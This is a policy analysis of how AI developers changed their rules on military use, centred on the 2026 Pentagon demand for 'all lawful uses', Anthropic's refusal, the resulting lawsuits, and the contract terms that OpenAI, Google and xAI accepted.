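Elon Musk's xAI competed directly with the four developers but had no military ban to drop. Klyman listed xAI's first open model, Grok-1, among those without an acceptable use policy. Under xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect that January, customers could not "critically harm" human life, destroy property, or develop biological weapons, chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The policy did not mention conventional weapons or military work. It prohibited espionage and spying as examples of breaking the law, so an intelligence agency acting legally could argue that the rule did not apply.

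xAI signed its Pentagon agreement six months later. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the version in force from August 2026, has the same short list of weapons and still no military clause.

xAI had not loosened any restrictions, so its agreement with the Pentagon cannot show that it copied rivals that had. But the agreement gave the Pentagon a willing American supplier regardless of what other developers decided. That strengthens the argument of Google's Demis Hassabis, who had defended removing the company's weapons pledge partly on the grounds that capable models were widely available. xAI did not yet have such an agreement in 2024, however, so it is a weak explanation for the changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that year.

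### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, a French developer, seems to have copied OpenAI's military ban and kept it after OpenAI removed its own. Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits content about activities likely to cause physical harm, and its first examples are "weapons development, military and warfare". OpenAI's old policy had almost the same heading and the same two examples in the same order, so Mistral's lawyers almost certainly started from OpenAI's text or from something based on it. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* shows that the clause was still there in May 2026, more than two years after OpenAI deleted its version.

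The clause did not keep Mistral out of defence:

- In November 2024, Hays reported that US defence agencies were testing Mistral's models, along with those of the four American developers.
- On 10 February 2025, Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes software for weapons and military vehicles and has supplied systems used in Ukraine. The Next Web's *Europe boosts military AI as Mistral and Helsing form defence tech alliance* (2025) covered the deal.
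- In March 2025, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a memorandum with Mistral. At the same event it launched a programme to develop autonomous robots that work in packs.
- On 16 December 2025, the ministry gave Mistral a three-year framework agreement. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making* listed staff work and operational decisions among the uses.

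Mistral could do this work because its policy does not apply to its open models or to products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reported that the models covered by the agreement run on France's own infrastructure. A French officer who used the ministry's system would therefore not break the policy, but one who used Mistral's public chatbot for the same task might.

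Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has been more willing than his American competitors to leave decisions about use to the customer. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to make those choices than a technology supplier does, but accepted that Mistral was responsible for choosing its customers. By then, defence made up 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, and the company had contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

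Mistral announced its partnership with Helsing six days after Google removed its pledge, too soon to have been a response to Google. It could have been a response to OpenAI's partnership with Anduril 68 days earlier, which also joined a language-model developer with a maker of military technology. But Mistral had less reason than an American company to fear losing its home government's business to OpenAI. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) presents the work as a way to ensure France's technological independence, which an American supplier could hardly offer. The French contracts suggest that demand from the French government could draw a developer into defence even without rivals competing for the same customer.

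Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, may have tightened its rules while its American rivals were loosening theirs. In April 2024, Klyman found seven developers that prohibited weapons-related content, and Cohere was not among them. Cohere's *Usage Policy* (2024), last updated that November, bars activities related to producing, selling, trafficking or marketing weapons. It also bars uses that could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury, but specifically allows back-office tasks such as summarising documents. It has no general rule against military customers.

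Cohere was also supplying models to Palantir's customers, according to Best of AI's *Cohere is quietly working with Palantir to deploy its AI models*, a summary of a press report from after the Anduril deal. The models ran on Foundry, Palantir's commercial platform, and Cohere declined to comment on military or intelligence uses. If Cohere did add its weapons rule in 2024, it was not simply matching the least restrictive rival. It also had less to gain from deleting rules, since its existing policy did not bar military office work.

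### Investors and public lenders

Some European investors, which did not compete with AI companies, relaxed their limits on defence earlier. The fund arm of SEB, a Swedish bank, tightened its exclusions in 2021 but let some of its funds buy defence shares again from April 2022, citing the worsening security situation in Europe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, took longer to loosen its restrictions. It used to finance technology with both civilian and military uses only if more than half of the project's expected revenue came from civilian use. It dropped this condition in May 2024, after EU leaders asked it to do more for defence. In March 2025 it opened its lending to purely military projects, but continued to exclude weapons and ammunition. OpenAI had similarly kept its rule against weapons when it allowed military work in January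 2024.

The European Investment Bank relaxed its restrictions on defence even though it was not competing with Anthropic for Pentagon contracts, so institutions could make such changes without any competition between AI developers. The bank's decisions are weaker evidence about why American developers relaxed theirs, because the bank was responding to a war in Europe and to the governments that own it.

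The timing is also evidence against the war in Ukraine being the main cause in the United States. Meta published its military ban for Llama 2 in July 2023, nearly seventeen months after the invasion, and OpenAI kept its ban until almost two years after it. If the war changed American executives' minds about military work, it did so slowly or only in combination with something else.

American technology investors had their own reasons for accepting defence work. A venture capitalist told Hays that avoidance of such work began to fade around 2022, when the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in an essay on "American Dynamism" that technology companies working on defence were supporting the national interest. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, said that seeking defence work had recently become more acceptable in technology circles, and pointed to the large contracts that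 Palantir and Anduril were winning. This change in opinion could have reached every AI company at once. It could also have spread by imitation, as the success of the first defence startups drew in investors and founders, so it does not clearly belong under either explanation.

### Which restrictions lasted

The Chinese company DeepSeek had the broadest written ban. Its October 2023 model licence prohibited "military use in any way" and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same restriction (DeepSeek, 2023). In March 2025 the company released an updated V3 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software. Awesome Capital's *DeepSeek updates V3 AI model, adopts new license* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did not formally announce the update.

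DeepSeek dropped its military ban seven weeks after Google removed its pledge, but it was probably not imitating Google. The new licence also dropped DeepSeek's restrictions on exploiting children, spreading harmful falsehoods and discriminating against people. The company surely had no wish to encourage those things, and it probably gave the military clause no special thought either. Klyman points out that a model with use restrictions is not open source in the strict sense, and that cautious corporate lawyers may prefer models without them. DeepSeek could have wanted a simpler licence for these reasons. A developer can therefore drop a military ban without pressure from an army or the example of a rival.

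None of these AI developers both kept a general military ban and stayed out of defence work. A narrower restriction has lasted longer in robotics. On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. In their open letter, reproduced in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the companies warned that untrustworthy people could misuse the robots.

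The pledge did not rule out military customers. The Independent quoted the companies as saying that they would review customers' plans "when possible" and that they had no objection to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves. Boston Dynamics' robot dog had already taken part in French Army tests as a scout, according to Vice's *Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots Kill*. The promise was closer to Google's old pledge on weapons than to OpenAI's ban on military use.

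None of the six seems to have formally withdrawn from the pledge. It is harder to establish whether they all kept it, and most of the doubt concerns Unitree, a Chinese company. A video from July 2022, before Unitree signed, showed one of its robots firing a gun that a Russian hoverbike manufacturer had reportedly fitted (Military Times, *Robotics companies don’t want robots weaponized*, 2022). Unitree later appeared in Chinese army propaganda, according to *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers* (2026). That does not prove that Unitree armed the robots or knowingly sold them to the army. By 2023 it accounted for more than 60% of the four-legged robots sold worldwide, so an army could easily have bought some through a dealer.

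The six companies made their pledge even though, as Military Times noted, some other robot makers were openly eager to arm their machines. If companies always lowered their standards to match their least restrictive competitor, the six would have abandoned the pledge or never made it. They may have given up little by keeping it, because they hoped to sell robots as co-workers in industry and companions at home, and few people want a companion robot that is also known as a weapon. OpenAI and Google had less reason to worry about this, since customers who use a chatbot to write emails don't see what the same model does for an army.

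## What rivals did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the same condition, and Anthropic refused. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on how these companies influence one another, because the other three had to decide what to do while one rival held out. The experiment was imperfect because the companies were watching each other and the government publicly punished Anthropic before OpenAI and Google had signed.

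### The demand for all lawful uses

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

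Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions. By January its rules for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, well beyond the foreign intelligence analysis it had allowed in 2024. But it refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had therefore loosened its rules a good deal for the Pentagon even though it refused the final terms, as one would expect if the developers faced common pressure.

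Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully buy scattered records about Americans and use a model to combine them into profiles of millions of people. A contract for all lawful uses would permit this until Congress changed the law.

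Pentagon officials seem to have objected more to a supplier having any say than to the two limits themselves. In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, Axios reported one official as saying that the limits left a large gray area and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a company. The official also claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic flatly denied this.

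The Pentagon made the same demand of all four developers, but only Anthropic's model, Claude, was already on classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified Pentagon work, where the clause hardly mattered. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, a source said people would use the models there for things like PowerPoint slides. The Pentagon was therefore asking Anthropic to give up limits on work it already did, and asking the other three to accept the clause as a condition of joining the classified networks.

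### The ultimatum and what followed

- 24 February 2026: Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- 26 February: Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
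- 27 February: At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.
- 2 March: OpenAI announced an amendment to that agreement.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company received the letter a day later.
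- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts.
- Late April: Google signed a classified agreement.
- 27 August: Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic.
- 25 September: An appeals court in Washington ruled against it in the second case.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He was pressuring Anthropic by pointing to more willing rivals, as a single buyer can do once some of its suppliers have made concessions. No record exists of officials applying similar pressure in 2024.

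According to one of Axios' sources, the public dispute helped the Pentagon show the other three companies how firm it would be in their own talks. Each company had seen how the government treated Anthropic before reaching its own agreement, so the agreements were not independent decisions.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in late March. The government appealed, and she made the block permanent in August. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the court found almost no evidence of such a risk.

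The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

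The second case concerned a supply-chain security law from 2018. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

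In September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

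The two courts disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. If Lin is right, a rival that refused quietly might only have lost a contract, but if the appeals court is right, any supplier that insisted on its own limits risked the same treatment as Anthropic. Neither court had ruled when OpenAI signed. By the time Google signed, Lin had blocked one designation and the appeals court had left the other in force.

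On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. Unless it does, the surviving designation will continue to bar the military and its contractors from using Claude.

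### OpenAI's limits and its contract

OpenAI accepted the clause Anthropic had refused, but claimed to have kept similar limits. The day after signing, OpenAI listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits.

The contract wording that OpenAI published is weaker than the list. It allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes". It forbids using them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't stop the models from directing it. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to narrow the ban by changing that policy.

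OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but cites that directive for a requirement to test autonomous systems. The wording on human control includes no date.

OpenAI's original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal and was in effect asking the public to trust it. After widespread criticism, Altman said the company had negotiated stricter terms. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought commercially. Axios' *Scoop*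 (2026) reported that OpenAI would need a further contract change to serve intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency.

This was a real improvement, since purchased data was one of the most obvious gaps. But the word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because OpenAI's clause does not cover a case Anthropic had warned about, in which Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

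OpenAI relied on technical safeguards as well as contract wording. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the contract does not provide for. This argument is convincing for a weapon that has to work without a connection, but a weapon with a network link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud. Preventing that would depend on the filters and the contract.

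Anthropic had much less technical control than OpenAI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce its usage policy, so its two limits existed only in the contract. OpenAI may therefore have accepted weaker contract language in exchange for better means of enforcing it. Amodei disagreed, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was writing in anger about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic.

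The contract papers released in September 2026 only partly show what OpenAI agreed to. An earlier draft included a request for models that rarely refuse requests, wording that OpenAI says it rejected. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, on testing and refining models for national security, but the Pentagon redacted all of the section's text. The Intercept concluded that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. That is a fair reading of the weapons clause, but it slightly overstates what the amended surveillance clause allows, since that clause seems to exclude some uses of purchased data that the law may allow.

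OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it publicly opposed the supply-chain risk designation. OpenAI would not have needed to do this if it had wanted only to take Anthropic's place, but it gave up little by making these requests after it had signed, and they also made the deal easier to defend to its own staff.

### Google, xAI and Meta

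xAI had accepted before the ultimatum. A senior administration official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three rivals was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. The company did not respond to Axios. It had never had a military ban, so the clause probably cost it less than it would have cost the others.

Google signed about two months after OpenAI. Its agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" and includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic had refused to give way on these same two subjects. Google's "should not" is weaker than the "will not" in OpenAI's contract. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and accepted that it has no right to veto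 lawful operational decisions.

The table compares the four developers' positions as far as the published and reported terms allow.

| Developer | Answer to all lawful uses | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Accepted before the ultimatum | No limits reported | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Refused | Two firm limits in the contract | Cannot see prompts or alter a deployed model |
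| OpenAI | Accepted on 27 February; amended on 2 March | Weapons limit tied to law and Pentagon policy; firmer surveillance limit | Keeps its own filters, according to OpenAI |
| Google | Accepted in late April | A statement that the system "should not" serve these uses | Must help adjust filters on request |

OpenAI's terms did not become a minimum for the industry. Google, the next company to sign, accepted weaker ones. It could have had OpenAI's terms if the Pentagon had agreed to offer them to everyone. Perhaps the Pentagon never made that offer, or Google did not insist on it.

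Meta was not one of the four developers under pressure, or one of the eight companies whose classified agreements the Pentagon announced in May: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. The Pentagon's demand would have meant little for Llama, because Meta had already permitted national security work in 2024 and has no control over a model that an agency runs on its own computers.

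Michael called the May agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic. He said the eight companies supported the armed forces "for all lawful use cases", and that the Pentagon would never again rely on a single AI provider. Anthropic's refusal thus made the Pentagon more eager to sign up Anthropic's rivals.

### Employees who sided with a rival

Some employees of Anthropic's competitors wanted their own companies to refuse too. In late February, about 250 staff at Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines". The New York Times described the employees as echoing Anthropic. DeepMind staff had cited Google's AI Principles when they objected to military work in 2024, but Google had since deleted the relevant promises, so employees in 2026 used a competitor's standard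 instead.

In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeals court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists it alongside briefs from retired military officers, former judges and civil liberties groups. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations also backed Anthropic. A company can accept all lawful uses and still fear a government that punishes suppliers for refusing, so the associations' support does not imply that they wanted limits on military AI.

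Dean signed the employees' brief, and his signature may have affected Google's negotiations. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because it had left Project Maven and partly because its employees were now supporting Anthropic in court. Google's two-month delay is poor evidence that its executives had doubts, because some of the hesitation was the Pentagon's.

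Alexander Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, has given the fullest account from inside Google. He organised the petition, recruited signatories for the brief and resigned after Google signed. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few star engineers, so he concentrated on Dean. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

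Turner also drafted a 25-page alternative to an all lawful uses contract. It had two main limits:

- Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, although purely defensive systems against munitions could use it.
- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already subjects of an investigation.

Under the draft, a seven-member body would have reviewed defence contracts and advised Google's leaders. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed any case in which they overrode its advice. Turner says he sent the draft to Hassabis on 1 April, that Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, and that they never gave him an assessment. In late April, more than 600 employees signed another letter, asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work, but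 Google signed an agreement to do it.

Outsiders can check some of this, because the brief and the 2018 pledge are public and reporters covered the petition and the contract. But Turner describes private conversations only briefly and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions. He says almost nothing about his lunch with Dean on 17 March. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean could have made that threat and still failed to secure limits.

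Turner is also a better witness to the staff campaign than to Google's reasons for signing, because he was not present when executives decided. He says senior managers assured him that Google would not accept an "all lawful uses" deal. He disagreed, and wrote a memo pointing to Google's large government business, its antitrust cases and its record of complying with the government when less was at stake. Google would have faced these pressures even if OpenAI had refused, and Turner cannot say how much OpenAI's example mattered to the executives.

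### Competing for a refuser's place

The rivals' agreements fit well with the explanation that developers were responding to a common pressure. The Pentagon made the same demand of all four developers. Three accepted it, while Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before refusing to drop the rest. None of the three needed Anthropic to agree first.

Competition also explains part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal left a vacancy on the classified networks that OpenAI helped to fill, so OpenAI was not simply copying a rival's concession. Axios reported before the deadline that the Pentagon's talks with the other developers had become more urgent because it might have to replace Claude. One developer's refusal can therefore encourage its rivals to loosen their rules.

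OpenAI would probably have reached some agreement even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, because it was already negotiating about classified work and Hegseth's January order applied to all suppliers. Anthropic's refusal more plausibly affected when OpenAI signed and how much attention OpenAI's terms received. Imitation is a more plausible explanation for Google, because by late April its executives could point to agreements at both xAI and OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that this was why they signed.

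Rivals also appear to have adopted some of Anthropic's stricter practice. OpenAI compared its limits with Anthropic's point by point and tightened its surveillance clause within days. Google's contract at least mentions the same two subjects. Anthropic's refusal had made it hard for a developer to sign without addressing them.

OpenAI may have arrived at its limits independently of Anthropic. Axios had reported that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's concerns, and OpenAI's usage policy already restricted automated decisions about national security. Public criticism seems to have prompted the March amendment, though critics could press OpenAI harder because they could compare it with Anthropic. There was a race to the top, but a limited one. Anthropic's example affected what its rivals said and some of what they wrote into contracts, but it did not persuade any of them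 to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

### Why the coercion of 2026 cannot explain 2024

It is tempting to conclude that the Pentagon must have forced the earlier changes too. The threshold model helps to show why this does not follow. In that model, a company weighs the benefit of loosening its rules, v, against a cost, c − dn, that falls as rivals move first. A threat adds a penalty p for refusing, so the company loosens its rules when:

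v + p ≥ c − dn

Suppose v is 4 and c is 7. Without a threat, the company loosens its rules only if its rivals' examples lower the cost by 3. With a threat of p = 3, it agrees even if its rivals have no influence on it. We therefore can't infer d, the number that measures imitation, from its agreement under threat. Rivals' examples might have strongly influenced OpenAI and Google in 2024 and still have been unnecessary in 2026.

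In 2024 there was no public threat, so p was zero or close to it. OpenAI deleted its military ban more than two years before Hegseth's ultimatum, under a different administration, and the Pentagon did not demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses until the fall of 2025. Before then it had accepted Anthropic's restrictions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then signed the July 2025 agreement, with both limits in place. The government's records contain no supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before the ultimatum.

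In 2024 the companies were deciding whether to seek military customers at all, and one that stayed out would have lost only possible future business. Anthropic entered the market, and by 2026 it had contracts, staff and partners that depended on the government, so the government could threaten its existing business. Anthropic told the court that the ban could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%.

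Fear of the government is hardest to rule out as a motive for Google, which deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025, after Trump took office. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023, speculated in an April 2025 interview that the company had worried about being "ill-treated by the current administration" if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information. Google's leaders could have feared this without any official threatening them, but they had not yet seen the government punish an AI developer for its restrictions. Five months after Google dropped its pledge, the Pentagon still signed an agreement with Anthropic, which had kept its restrictions.
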